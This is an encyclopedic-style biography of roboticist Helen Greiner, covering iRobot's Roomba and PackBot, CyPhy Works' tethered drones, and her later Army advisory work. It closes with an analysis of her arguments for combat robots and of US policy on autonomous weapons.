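# Helen Greiner's Career in Robotics, from iRobot to the US Army

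## MIT and iRobot, 1990 to 2008

Helen Greiner (born in London in December 1967) is an American roboticist and entrepreneur who founded iRobot with two others in 1990. The Massachusetts company makes the Roomba, a self-guided home vacuum cleaner on sale since 2002. For many years it also made the PackBot, a tracked robot that one soldier can carry and that armies use for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Greiner resigned from her job at iRobot in October 2008. That year she also founded the drone company CyPhy Works, which she left in 2017. She became a robotics adviser to the US Army in 2018, and in 2020 she took charge of Tertill, which sold a robot that weeds gardens.

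Greiner's robots differ widely in how much human control they need. An autonomous robot senses, decides and acts without a person steering each step, while a remotely operated robot is controlled by a person who watches its sensors from a distance. Many robots combine the two, but iRobot's main products were near opposite extremes.

### From MIT to a company

Greiner's family moved to the United States when she was five, and she grew up on Long Island. She traces her interest in robots to *Star Wars* and its small robot R2-D2. She says she saw the film at eleven, though the Immigrant Learning Center, a Massachusetts non-profit that profiles immigrant entrepreneurs, gives her age as ten. In 2006, she told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that she was already tinkering with the family's TRS-80, an early home computer, at the time and could see how such a machine might lead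 to one like R2-D2.

Greiner earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from MIT in 1989 and a master's in computer science in 1990, according to *Alumni Spotlight*, a profile by MIT's mechanical engineering department. She did her graduate work at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. As a student she also made gripper systems for satellites at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the centre in California that builds robotic spacecraft for NASA. She met Colin Angle, a fellow student, in her first year. Rodney Brooks was an MIT professor whose ideas about robot control became the basis of iRobot's machines.

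The company began in August 1990 as IS Robotics and took the name iRobot in 2000. iRobot's *Prospectus* (2005), issued for its initial public offering, names Greiner as a co-founder. But it also records that before joining iRobot she had founded California Cybernetics to commercialise JPL technology, and that she became a director only in July 1994. Brooks had been a director since 1990 and Angle since 1992.

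In the early years the three founders shared the same work. Greiner told the Associated Press in 2005 that they started at 10:30 a.m., napped on office couches in the late afternoon and then stayed in the machine shop until 3 a.m. Later they took separate roles, with Brooks keeping his professorship and supplying the technical direction while Angle ran the company. Greiner created the division that sold to government and industry and oversaw its military robots, according to the MIT Alumni Association's *From Floor-Sweepers to Flying Robots*. She was also prominent in the search for investors.

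### The contract years

iRobot sold no consumer products in its first decade. It sold robots to university laboratories, beginning with Genghis, a six-legged walking machine, but the margins were too thin to fund growth. According to Durant (2003) in *Technology Review*, the company next took on research contracts from bodies such as the Office of Naval Research, which paid for more engineers, and then joint projects with large companies.

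iRobot built a robot that went deep into oil wells, a legged robot for underwater mines, and a robotic fish. With the toy company Hasbro, it developed My Real Baby, a doll that responded to how its owner treated it. In the summer of 2002, a robot adapted from the company's military designs climbed shafts in the Great Pyramid at Giza for National Geographic. The archaeologists wanted to see past a blockage they took for a door. Greiner told Knowledge at Wharton that the Egyptian authorities let the team drill through it only after about 50 trials. The camera showed another blockage behind it.

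Money was short throughout. One robot burst into flames at three in the morning on the day it had to ship so that the company could pay its bills. According to Joe Jones, iRobot's first full-time employee, in TechRepublic's *Joe Jones*, Angle used to joke that in the first two years the founders never started a month with enough money to meet payroll at the end of it. Even in 2002, contract work brought in $7.2 million and cost $11.9 million to carry out. But that work gave the company a stock of designs, and both of its successful products drew on them.

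### Roomba

A home cleaning robot has to work around furniture it hasn't encountered before. In the 1980s, robots were usually designed to build a complete internal model of their surroundings and reason about each action before taking it. Brooks noticed that insects move around very well with tiny brains, and he proposed stacking simple behaviours instead, each tied directly to the sensors. In the cleaning robot described in iRobot's prospectus, the bottom layer, "Avoid collision", has the highest priority. The top layer, "Clean floor", takes effect only while the behaviours below it, which include recharging the battery, are satisfied. All the layers run at once, and the robot doesn't need a predefined plan for each room.

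The early Roomba could use cheap parts because it worked without a map. It detected obstacles with a bumper, followed walls, and otherwise crossed the floor in a partly random pattern, with a spiral routine that iRobot had first written for a robot meant to clear minefields. It passed over some patches many times, but it covered most of a room without having to know where it was. Stairs were the main hazard, and Greiner described three defences to Knowledge at Wharton: infrared sensors pointing down at the floor, then a sensor that registers a wheel dropping, then a high-friction pad that stops the body from sliding over. An acoustic sensor detected dirt. From 2004, the Discovery model could also find its charger when its battery ran low by following infrared beams from the base station.

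Power was the other constraint. A household vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, far more than a small battery can supply for long, so the Roomba combined sweeping with a very low-power vacuum. The founders aimed for a price of $200, when rival machines cost well over $1,000. The Roomba went on sale in September 2002, and by October 2005 iRobot had sold more than 1.5 million.

Accounts of who designed the Roomba conflict. The Immigrant Learning Center says Greiner was one of three people who designed the first version, and MIT MechE calls her a co-developer. The Charles River Museum's *Joe Jones* calls Jones the principal inventor, and the museum's *Helen Greiner* describes her part as commercial and strategic.

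The detailed evidence favours Jones and his colleagues as the Roomba's designers. In Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones recounts building a floor-cleaning robot called Rug Warrior in 1989, which picked up simulated dirt at a demonstration but could not clean his apartment. In the summer of 1999 he and Paul Sandin wrote iRobot a proposal for an inexpensive cleaner named DustPuppy, then worked on it full-time for three years. The patent *Autonomous floor-cleaning robot* (2014) lists Jones, Newton Mack, David Nugent and Sandin as inventors. A patent doesn't name everyone who shaped a product, but Greiner's own words also support this account. She told Keller (2008) that the Roomba "was started by a guy" at the company who wanted to make something everyone could have. Her endorsement of Jones's *Dancing with Roomba* (2026) presents her as the company's president when the robot came to market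 and credits "the core design team" with the work. She seems to have led the company that backed the Roomba, but not to have designed it.

### PackBot

The PackBot grew out of a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, to develop small mobile robots for soldiers in cities. iRobot, JPL, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California built a prototype nicknamed Urbie, and iRobot then led development of the field version.

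The robot drove on two tracks, and its main feature was a pair of shorter tracked arms, or flippers, that could turn through a full circle. They levered it over kerbs and rubble, pulled it up stairs, and set it upright again if it landed on its back. According to NASA, the basic model weighed about 18 kilograms, stood less than 20 centimetres high and could reach 14 kilometres an hour. Soldiers could throw it through a window. Greiner told the technology site Engadget in 2004 that it survived drops of 20 feet, but the prospectus, which carried legal liability for errors, gives a figure of ten feet onto concrete.

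The first PackBots went to Afghanistan in July 2002, before development was complete. General Jack Keane, then the Army's second-ranking officer, had seen pictures of soldiers clearing caves with grappling hooks and wanted to know why they weren't using the robots the military had paid for. The troops were sceptical, but Greiner told Durant that they changed their minds outside a dark cave last occupied by someone hostile. iRobot sent one of its managers along, and engineers at home changed the software in response to complaints, sometimes before the next mission.

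Some of the robots moved to Iraq in the spring of 2003, where their work became bomb disposal. A heavier model had an arm about two metres long that let a technician inspect a roadside bomb and place a charge beside it. Crews grew attached to the machines. *iRobot's PackBot on the front lines* describes one team that named its robot Scooby Doo and put a mark on its camera head for every device it disarmed, until a bomb destroyed the robot. When PackBot number 129 came back in pieces in April 2004, Greiner told Engadget, "better a robot than a soldier." She said in 2006 that the robots had saved dozens of American lives. That is plausible, since the robots approached bombs in place of technicians, but the number comes from the company and nobody has published a count to support it.

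A person drove all of these machines. In 2003 the operator wore a vest with a computer in it, watched the robot's camera through an eyepiece and steered with a joystick. A later model used a controller like a PlayStation's, and in Boston Magazine's *Heavy Mettle* Greiner said that for young soldiers the training was "already done". The Associated Press reported in May 2005 that none of iRobot's military robots had autonomous capabilities, but six months later the prospectus advertised military robots that could follow waypoints and circle a building unaided. The accounts differ partly because robots in the laboratory could do more than those in the field. The Army was funding a research project, Wayfarer, to make a PackBot scout streets by itself. The accounts also differ in what they count as autonomy. Even when a soldier chose where a PackBot went, it handled some things on its own, such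 as managing motor heat and avoiding obstacles.

Although the Roomba and the more expensive PackBot ran versions of the same control software, only the Roomba acted on its own. The difference makes sense because their mistakes have different consequences. A Roomba can return to a missed corner the next day and is too light to hurt anyone, but a robot beside a bomb may get only one attempt, and someone has to judge what its camera is showing. Greiner also objected on principle to letting robots decide for themselves whether to take a human life, the Associated Press reported. None of iRobot's robots carried weapons at the time, but the company was developing the PackBot's ability to carry payloads, possibly including weapons. Her objection did not rule out an armed robot controlled by a person.

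Published counts of PackBots run from 150 to more than 6,000, and they count different things:

- The 150 is the number the Associated Press gave in May 2005 for robots the military had deployed. It happens to match the size of a Navy order that March, worth $18.4 million, which Crane, in *More iRobot Packbot Robotic Infantry Soldiers Headed to Afghanistan and Iraq*, reported, but that order was for delivery by the end of the year.
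- The prospectus gives more than 300 as sales to the US military over three years, most of them sent to Afghanistan or Iraq. In 2006 GCN's *Tuning in to robot wisdom* (2006) had the same 300 as deliveries to the Defense Department, while Greiner spoke of more than 300 in Iraq. Hers was probably the sales total, loosely applied.
- A conference biography from about 2008, TePRA's *Helen Greiner, Co-Founder, iRobot Corp*, has more than 1,500 delivered to military and civil defence forces worldwide, so it includes foreign buyers.
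- Figures of 4,000, from around 2012, and of over 6,000, in Pransky, in *The Pransky interview*, from 2015, are running totals that take in robots since destroyed or retired.

If the 1,500 figure is right, about three-quarters of the 6,000 shipped after Greiner left the company. Pransky's profile therefore overstates her role in crediting her with leading the "creation and deployment" of all of them.

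### Posts, investors and the share offering

Greiner was never iRobot's chief executive, though some profiles call her that. Angle held that post from June 1997, the same month Greiner became president. She succeeded Brooks as chairman of the board in February 2004. Later biographies, including GES 2016's *Greiner, Helen*, agree that her presidency ended in 2004 and her chairmanship in October 2008. Pransky lists her as president from 1994 to 2008, but the start date must be wrong because the prospectus lists Angle as president from November 1992 until 1997. As chairman, she was a full-time employee who came into the office daily.

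The company did not try for venture capital until it was eight years old, and Greiner said that almost every major firm in the country turned her down. Profiles usually say that she raised $35 million. The share sales listed in the prospectus come to slightly more:

| Date | Round | Raised (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | A | 1.6 |
| August 1999 | B | 1.0 |
| February 2000 | C | 5.5 |
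| August–September 2001 | D | 7.0 |
| February–May 2003 | E | 13.0 |
| November 2004 | F | 10.0 |
| **Total** | | **38.1** |

The first five rounds total $28.1 million, which matches the $28 million that Durant reported in October 2003. By then the Roomba was increasing iRobot's revenue, which rose from $14.8 million in 2002 to $95 million in 2004. The company made a profit of $219,000 in 2004, after losing $7.4 million in 2003.

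iRobot went public in November 2005 at $24 a share, above the range of $21 to $23 that investors had expected, according to the newspaper report *Test for iRobot*. The offering was for 4.3 million shares and $103.2 million in all, but about a quarter of the shares belonged to existing owners who were selling. iRobot itself received $72.8 million after the underwriters' fees, and the $75 million that some biographies give for the whole offering is close to that part of it. Greiner owned 8.5 per cent of the company beforehand, against 11.1 for Angle and 12.0 for Brooks. She sold about 82,000 shares and kept 1.6 million, worth some $39 million at the offering price.

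### Her forecasts of 2004

The film *I, Robot*, which came out in 2004, is set in 2035 among humanoid servants. Engadget asked Greiner what robots would really be like by then. She said there would be no such humanoids, because power, motors, sensors and perception software were all "just not close", and even if they arrived, hiring a person would cost less. She thought humanoid servants might exist in perhaps 100 years. But she expected household chores to be "a thing of the past" within 30 years, with separate machines for floors, windows, closets, lawns and toilets. She also predicted that every police car would carry a robot, and that sending an officer into an unknown situation without one would be unthinkable. Robots would fetch water for the elderly and check that they took their medicine.

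These forecasts still have eight or nine years to run, and the one about humanoids now looks the least safe. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid, at $20,000, which is less than a full-time housekeeper earns in a year in the United States. Her argument about cost has weakened much faster than she expected. Her doubts about ability have held up better, because 1X planned to have its staff steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned, much as operators steered the PackBot. Whether such machines become the "real servants" she ruled out depends on how much they can eventually do without that help.

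Greiner was right that single-purpose robots would do household chores, but probably too hopeful about how many. Such robots vacuum, mop and mow in many homes, but people still tidy the closets and scrub the toilets. Police use of robots is well behind her forecast. Bomb squads and tactical teams have most of the ground robots, and ordinary patrol cars don't carry them. When American police send a machine ahead of the officers, it is increasingly a drone.

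### Departure and the sale of the military business

On October 22, 2008, iRobot announced that Greiner was resigning as chairman and that Angle would replace her. iRobot's *Form 8-K* (2008), the notice it filed with the securities regulator, shows that she was also giving up her employment, effective October 24, in return for a year's base salary and other benefits. She remained on the board as an outside director. The announcement cited "other interests and opportunities within the robot industry". A spokeswoman told Xconomy's *IRobot Co-Founder Greiner Resigns as Chair of Board* that both sides had agreed on the move, but was otherwise vague. Brooks had left the month before to start his own robot company. iRobot had just reported a profitable quarter but was still losing money for the year, and no public document links her exit to those results.

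iRobot kept both its home and military businesses for another seven years. In February 2016 it agreed to sell the military business to Arlington Capital Partners, a private equity firm, for up to $45 million. iRobot continued as a maker of home robots until its bankruptcy in December 2025. The new owners named the military business Endeavor Robotics. FLIR Systems, a maker of thermal cameras, bought it in 2019 for $385 million, more than eight times the 2016 price. Teledyne Technologies acquired the PackBot when it took over FLIR in 2021.

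## CyPhy Works and its tethered drones, 2008 to 2019

When Greiner left iRobot in October 2008, she told Xconomy that she had no other company in mind. By early 2009 she had founded The Droid Works. Xconomy's *IRobot Co-Founder Greiner Launches Stealth Robotics Company, The Droid Works* quoted an e-mail in which she said that its first project was an unmanned aircraft but disclosed almost nothing else. Later accounts date the founding to 2008, which would be at most ten weeks after her resignation. The Droid Works soon became CyPhy Works (pronounced "sci-fi"). It specialised in tethered drones, hovering aircraft connected to the ground by a thin cable that carries power and data.

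### Why aircraft, and why a cable

Greiner moved to aircraft because the air has fewer obstacles than the ground. In *She, Robot*, an interview published in Foreign Affairs in early 2015, she said that drones let designers "cheat a little", since a flying robot has fewer things to detect, classify and avoid. Above the treetops there are no roads, pedestrians or rivers. iRobot had needed bumpers on the Roomba and flippers on the PackBot to cope with obstacles that an aircraft could fly over.

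A hovering drone uses far more energy than a ground robot because it must constantly hold itself up, while a ground robot can stop and wait. Ackerman (2014) reported in *CyPhy Works’ New Drone Fits in Your Pocket, Flies for Two Hours* that battery-powered hovering drones could stay in the air for 10 or perhaps 20 minutes. Greiner said that was about enough time to enter a building and find a person before the robot went dead. A larger battery gives only a limited benefit because the drone must lift the extra weight.

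The cable takes the battery's weight off the aircraft. "I believe in cheating on technological problems," Greiner said in Innovation Toronto's *This UAV Can Stay Aloft Indefinitely*. A base station on the ground draws power from the grid or a swappable battery and sends it up two thin copper wires. The cable also carries commands up and high-definition video down. The aircraft can stay up for as long as the ground power lasts and nothing breaks.

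The cable also replaces the radio link, which is a drone's weak point in a war. An opponent can jam the radio signal with noise or, with more skill, study it and take control of the aircraft. CyPhy called its link "unjammable", which was a fair description of the connection between base and aircraft. But CyPhy also offered to send the video through the cloud, where it needed the same protection as any other internet traffic.

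In exchange, the aircraft could go no farther than its cable, and somebody had to place and power the base. CyPhy's 2012 announcement, carried by Nanowerk, compared the system to the tethers of underwater robots, but water supports most of the weight of those cables, while a drone has to lift its own. CyPhy got the cable down to about the weight of a phone-charging cord. The company also had to deal with wind and reel the line in and out, and Greiner called the spooler "a whole new invention". In 2012 she objected to the word "tether" because it suggested a robot that couldn't move freely, but by 2015 she was using it herself.

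### EASE and the Pocket Flyer

CyPhy designed its first aircraft to look inside buildings. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Persistence on a Leash*, a CyPhy engineer had heard the police chief who handled the Columbine school shooting say that he would have sent officers in sooner if he could have seen inside. The National Science Foundation funded a first study in 2009, and DARPA took over the project in 2010. The National Institute of Standards and Technology separately provided $2.4 million for hovering robots that could inspect bridges without closing lanes. CyPhy worked on the bridge project with Georgia Tech, according to NIST's project brief.

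CyPhy unveiled the Extreme Access System for Entry, or EASE, in December 2012. Xconomy's *Xconomist of the Week* gave its design limits as 300 feet (about 90 metres) up and 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) from the operator. EASE carried its spool of cable on board and unwound it as it flew, so the cable lay slack behind it and could catch on a door frame without holding the aircraft back. The cable also helped indoors, where radio signals often fail around a corner or up a flight of stairs. Popular Science's *Startup CyPhy Shows Off New Drone That Can Slip Through Windows* reported that CyPhy flew EASE through buildings at Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia.

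Greiner told Ackerman that special forces and bomb-disposal teams liked CyPhy's robots but had no room for them in their packs. So the company built the Pocket Flyer, which weighed 80 grams and fitted in a trouser pocket. A soldier would steer it from a phone or tablet. It carried 250 feet (76 metres) of wire in a replaceable cartridge and flew for two hours or more, at least six times as long as a typical battery-powered drone. The Air Force paid for a production version, and CyPhy delivered a few.

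### PARC

The Persistent Aerial Reconnaissance and Communications system, or PARC, had the simpler job of going straight up and staying there. Greiner gave the more convincing account of its origin at its unveiling in 2012. She said that about halfway through the development of EASE, potential customers had asked for an aircraft they could leave in place. In the Defense Department's story, customers asked for PARC after they had seen the miniature Pocket Flyer, but that order can't be right, because CyPhy didn't show the Pocket Flyer until 2014. CyPhy later chose PARC because a small company could afford to bring only one of the two designs to market, and PARC had more demand.

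The first PARC had four rotors. The later version had six, measured about three feet across and weighed 15 pounds (7 kilograms). It could lift cameras or radio relays to about 400 feet (120 metres), though Greiner sometimes said 500. The Defense Department credits it with more than 200 hours of continuous flight; a good battery drone can fly for 20 minutes. The 200-hour figure probably comes from CyPhy, and AINonline's *U.S. Army Evaluates One of a New Breed of Tethered Drones* (2016) said only "days at a time".

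At the push of a button, PARC took off, climbed and held its position without a pilot, but people chose the spot and watched the video. Greiner called it "more like a near-earth satellite than a drone" and saw not needing a pilot as its selling point. She told Fortune in October 2015 that customers disliked having to launch and land ordinary drones repeatedly because they had to pay someone to do it.

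CyPhy's first military order on record, announced in July 2016, came from the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, which buys equipment quickly for units abroad. An Army officer told ExecutiveBiz that the force had bought one system to help assess solutions to a need reported by a deployed unit. The Defense Department later wrote that the Army and Marine Corps had deployed PARCs, partly through special operations forces. Greiner said a Special Forces representative had told her the drones were saving lives, but she gave no cases or numbers. Two PARCs also watched the Boston Marathon for the Massachusetts emergency agency.

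CyPhy also tried deliveries, and in September 2016 it announced a partnership with UPS to test drone flights to hard-to-reach places. Fortune's *Meet the woman working to make delivery by drone a reality* (2016) described a trial in which an eight-pound drone carried an asthma inhaler. Greiner had predicted in 2015 that drones would deliver consumer goods within five years. Drone deliveries had begun in a few American towns by 2020, but CyPhy had closed by then.

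### LVL 1

CyPhy's one consumer product had no cable. An ordinary multi-rotor drone leans in the direction it flies, so its camera needs a gimbal, a motorised mount that cancels the lean. Kenneth Sebesta, a CyPhy engineer, found a way to avoid the lean while trying to make PARC steadier in wind. He angled and twisted the arms of a six-rotor aircraft so that the rotors no longer pointed straight up. The software could then push the aircraft sideways by changing the rotors' relative speeds, while the body stayed level and the camera sat inside it. Greiner told Robohub in *CyPhy LVL 1 Drone with Helen Griener* (2015) that hobby shops spent much of their time repairing broken gimbals.

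The company offered the drone, LVL 1, on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in May 2015, with a goal of $250,000. It raised more than $882,000 from about 1,500 people. Greiner told Robohub that the main obstacle was finding people and time, because CyPhy was small and hadn't cut back its industrial work. In August the company announced that LVL 1 would be 20 per cent smaller than promised, and some backers asked for refunds.

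CyPhy cancelled the drone in April 2016 and refunded the rest. DRONE.jp reported a tweet in which Greiner blamed late components. DroningON's *CyPhy LVL1 shock Kickstarter cancellation* (2016) found it odd that the company hadn't asked backers whether they would wait, and suspected that LVL 1 had never been a priority. sUAS News' *Bye bye Helen Greiner's CyPhy* (2016) also expressed disappointment, but praised the refunds. Refunds were not guaranteed in crowdfunding, and one backer who looked up the project years later, atomic14 (2023), assumed he had lost his money until he found the refund in his e-mail.

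### Investors and a new chief executive

Greiner raised money for drones much more easily than she had for iRobot. In July 2015 she said that investors had come to her and that "now everyone wants drones" (Sellers, 2015, *Robot queen takes to the skies*). She predicted that CyPhy would become "a multibillion company". That October, CyPhy closed its largest round, $22 million, led by Bessemer Venture Partners.

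Press reports and regulatory filings give this sequence:

| Date | Source of funds | Amount (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 | Equity | 1.75 |
| 2011 | Equity | 1.2 |
| November 2013 | Round including Lux Capital | 7.0 |
| Early 2015 | Motorola Solutions, probably a loan convertible into shares | 2.5 |
| October 2015 | Series B | 22.0 |
| June–July 2018 | At least $4.5 million of it debt | 9.7 |
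| **Total** | | **44.15** |

The table helps explain why published totals differ. Xconomy's *After Departing CyPhy, Helen Greiner to Help U.S. Army in Robotics* counted at least $34.75 million before the June 2018 debt. Adding that debt gives $39 million, the total in most reports of the closure, so those reports leave out the money raised in July. Global Venturing's *Aria Insights comes down to earth* gives more than $46 million, but the rounds it lists total about $44 million.

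Greiner lost her job as chief executive less than a year after the company's big funding round. On September 14, 2016, Primack (2016) reported in *Helen Greiner Is No Longer CEO of CyPhyWorks* that she would become chief technology officer. Lance Vanden Brook, a former sales executive at the warehouse-robot company Kiva Systems, replaced her. An unnamed source told Primack that Greiner was overextended and needed to concentrate on making the drones reliable. The source said the company had first thought of hiring a chief operating officer, then decided on a chief executive who was more focused on sales. Kiva's former president, Amy Villeneuve, became chair of the board.

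Late 2017 is the best-supported date for Greiner's complete departure from CyPhy, though accounts range from late 2016 to late 2018. A company spokesperson said in June 2018 that she had left in late 2017 and given up her board seat, and a business directory, inknowvation's *CyPhy Works Inc*, notes a new management team from late 2017 on. Xconomy's *Pivot to Software* gives late 2016, perhaps through confusion with her change of job that September, but she was still speaking about PARC's prospects to a drone news site in 2017. Bloomberg later wrote that she left in late 2018 to advise the Army, but the Army had sworn her in by early June of that year, so the date, the reason or both must be wrong.

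### Aria Insights and the sale to FLIR

On January 15, 2019, CyPhy renamed itself Aria Insights, after a word for a flock of canaries, and turned from building drones to analysing what they recorded. Vanden Brook told Xconomy that military and intelligence customers were happy to assign as many people as it took to watch drone video, but businesses wanted to cut staff: "Having someone watch video for 16 hours is not very valuable." PARC flew without a pilot but still needed someone to watch its video. Aria intended to replace that person with machine-learning software that would raise an alert when something needed attention.

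The company had 35 employees and planned to hire up to ten more. It promised a software platform by the end of March. On March 21, about nine weeks after the relaunch, it shut down. Vanden Brook confirmed the date to DRONELIFE but gave no reason.

FLIR Systems bought Aria's patents and some of its equipment that autumn for an undisclosed price. It had also bought iRobot's former military business in 2019. FLIR already sold a kit for tethering its own drones. Roger Wells, a FLIR vice-president, told Cowan in *FLIR Systems enhances tethered UAS operations* that Aria had solved hard problems in converting power, managing the cable and controlling the aircraft.

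### Why the company failed

In a 2019 Bloomberg story, which IndustryWeek ran as *Drone Bubble Bursts, Wiping Out Startups and Hammering VC Firms*, Greiner blamed pressure from investors to begin commercial sales before she was ready. She advised founders to find backers who would support them through delays.

Some evidence supports this. The 2015 round paid for PARC's commercial launch and for sales staff, and within a year a sales executive had replaced Greiner. But CyPhy was already seven years old when it raised that money, and Greiner had promoted the launch enthusiastically. She said the idea for LVL 1, which stretched the company further, came from its engineers. She also didn't run the company in its last two and a half years, so early pressure to sell can't be the whole explanation.

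The other causes Bloomberg cited affected the whole industry: fast-moving Chinese technology, slow regulation, and many start-ups and freelance pilots driving down prices. At least 25 drone start-ups closed in that decade. Chinese competition probably hurt LVL 1 more than PARC, because a cheap camera drone competed directly with LVL 1 but couldn't stay up for days as PARC could.

Greiner complained that American drone rules were driving the industry abroad, and CyPhy needed an exemption before customers could fly PARC commercially. But Mitchell argued in *It's Time To Cut The Cord* that the main reason to tether a drone was to get around the ban on flying beyond the operator's sight. If so, slow regulation also protected CyPhy from untethered competitors.

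Weak commercial demand seems the most likely main cause of CyPhy's failure. Vanden Brook's complaint about paying people to watch video supports this, and DRONELIFE concluded that military and security customers had not been enough to sustain a hardware business. Mitchell doubted the long-term market for tethered robots, though he wrote that the cause of the failure was "not immediately clear". There was some market, since Elistair, Fotokite and Hoverfly were competing for it and FLIR wanted CyPhy's technology. CyPhy may have cost too much to run for the number of aircraft it could sell. As a private firm, it didn't publish its revenue, its unit costs or the number of PARCs it sold, so outsiders can't tell whether more patient investors would have saved it.

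## Adviser to the US Army from 2018

Greiner had sold robots to the military for much of her career. In early June 2018, some months after she left CyPhy Works, the Army swore her in as a highly qualified expert in robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. The Defense Department makes such appointments, for up to six years, to bring in people with special knowledge from universities and companies, according to Xconomy.

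Greiner joined the office of the Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology. Bruce Jette, who had spent 28 years in the military, had taken over the office that January, as Suits (2018) reported in *Army officially welcomes new senior acquisition official*. The office oversees Army equipment from research through testing and purchase to disposal, and its head is also science adviser to the Secretary of the Army, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Bruce Jette*. Greiner's post was advisory, and one of her main tasks was to identify promising technologies for future unmanned vehicles.

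She gave her reasons in a LinkedIn post, quoted by the biography website MY HERO Project. She wrote that the Army needed more robots and AI "to keep its technological advantage". She also recalled walking around iRobot after the attacks of September 11, 2001, muttering that its robots could help soldiers if only they could get there. By then she said the military credited those robots with saving hundreds of soldiers and thousands of civilians, far more than the dozens of American lives she had claimed in 2006.

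Greiner already knew the defence sector well. Her GES 2016 biography lists terms on the Army Science Board, which gives the Army outside technical advice, and on a visiting committee of the Army War College. She had also served as a trustee of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), the defence industry's main trade body, and been elected president of the Robotics Technology Consortium.

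Published accounts of her career don't give the date she left the Army. She still held the post in August 2019 and took charge of Tertill in 2020, so she probably served about two of the possible six years.

### The case for robots in combat

On April 24, 2019, Greiner gave a keynote at the NDIA's robotics conference in Columbus, Georgia. The conference programme, *2019 Robotics Capabilities Conference & Exhibition* (2019), described it as a talk about how the Army was changing its purchasing. But in her slides, *Military Robot Development*, she also argued for using robots in combat.

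She started with the drawbacks. Robots are complex, which can make them less reliable and harder to repair. Some sensors, such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), send out energy that an enemy can detect. Robots are also less autonomous than a soldier and have no "common sense". She wrote that there "better be darn good reasons" to use robots, given these drawbacks.

Her main reason was that robots can take risks that soldiers shouldn't. A soldier who sees a possible attacker may have to fire at once or die. A robot can get closer, check for non-combatants, wait for a commander's approval and "shoot second". If the other side fires first, its intentions are much clearer, and waiting has put a robot at risk rather than a soldier. Robots can also stay out longer, and their designers don't have to provide comfort or protection for a crew.

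This is the best part of her case, because she uses the robot's expendability as a reason for restraint. It depends on the robot being cheap enough to lose. Telling a farmer from a fighter also takes the common sense that she had just said robots lack, so presumably a person would check through the robot's camera, which requires a working link to the robot.

Greiner then answered four objections:

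| Objection | Her reply |
|---|---|
| The enemy will disrupt communications | Robots will become more autonomous |
| The enemy can spot the sensors | Passive sensor techniques will mature |
| Robots have no common sense | Neither do missiles, so use them appropriately |
| The technology isn't ready | The only way to make it ready is to build it |

Her reply about sensors is correct but incomplete. Passive sensors, such as ordinary and thermal cameras and microphones, only receive signals, so they don't reveal the robot. But a remotely operated robot usually sends video to its operator by radio, and an enemy can detect that transmission.

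The PackBot supports her reply about readiness, since it went to Afghanistan unfinished and improved through use. But it was an unarmed scout, so a fault might mean losing the robot. Learning from mistakes in the field is much harder to defend with an armed robot, because a fault may kill the wrong person.

### Jammed links and missiles

The reply about communications seems to conflict with her main argument. If a robot has to act on its own because the enemy has cut its link, it can't also wait for a commander to approve a shot.

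The best answer is to treat moving and firing separately. A robot that loses contact could take cover, retrace its route or keep watching, but hold its fire until the link returns. A commander could also approve a particular target before the robot loses contact. US policy at the time took this approach. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2012) defined a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. It barred such weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if they lost contact.

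This answer removes the contradiction, but it gives an enemy who knows that a robot holds its fire when jammed a strong reason to jam it. An army that keeps losing robots this way will be tempted to let them shoot. Greiner returned to the subject in August 2019, at a conference of the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International in Washington. She urged companies to develop new kinds of autonomy to overcome attacks on sensors and data links, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army robotics expert urges industry to get involved with unmanned enabling technologies* (2019). Neither the slides nor that report makes clear whether she meant autonomy in firing as well as in movement. She probably didn't, given her earlier objection to letting robots decide whether to kill, which Boing Boing (2005) also reported. But she made that objection 14 years earlier, and she neither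 repeated nor withdrew it in the slides.

Critics of autonomous weapons would also object to her comparison with missiles. A missile has no common sense, but a person usually chooses its target. A robot that chose its own targets would remove the human judgment that makes the missile acceptable.

Greiner's best defence is that people don't always choose a missile's exact target either. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch. The Defense Department still counts these as semi-autonomous if crews fire them so that the seeker is likely to find only the intended target. The crew controls the missile by limiting where and when it can search. "Use appropriately" could similarly mean sending robots only where there is little for them to hit by mistake.

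That defence works best for short missions in places without civilians. A missile usually hits within minutes of launch, so the scene is unlikely to change much. Greiner counted longer missions among the advantages of robots, but over several hours a family may walk into an area that was empty when the commander approved the mission.

Human judgment can also fail. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping human judgment, and opens with a platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. An operator far from the shooting would at least be in less danger than those soldiers, which favours the remotely operated robot in Greiner's argument but doesn't support a robot that decides alone.

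In her slides, Greiner also didn't specify who would check for non-combatants, what a robot should do if approval never came, or who would be responsible for a mistaken shot. She may have addressed some of this aloud during the talk.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

In 2019, Directive 3000.09 required that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban the weapons. What counts as "appropriate" is open to argument. Semi-autonomous weapons went through the ordinary purchasing process. So did supervised autonomous systems that defended bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they didn't select people as targets.

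Other autonomous weapons that used lethal force needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defense secretary could waive most of these requirements in urgent cases. In March 2019, a month before Greiner's keynote, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed this review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive didn't cover unarmed robots, so it didn't apply to most of the scouting machines she was promoting.

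The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It keeps the rule on human judgment and the two senior reviews, and adds requirements for AI, including a way to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. It drops the sentence about lost communications. This probably matters less than it seems, because a weapon designed to pick its own targets when its link fails now counts as autonomous and normally needs senior review.

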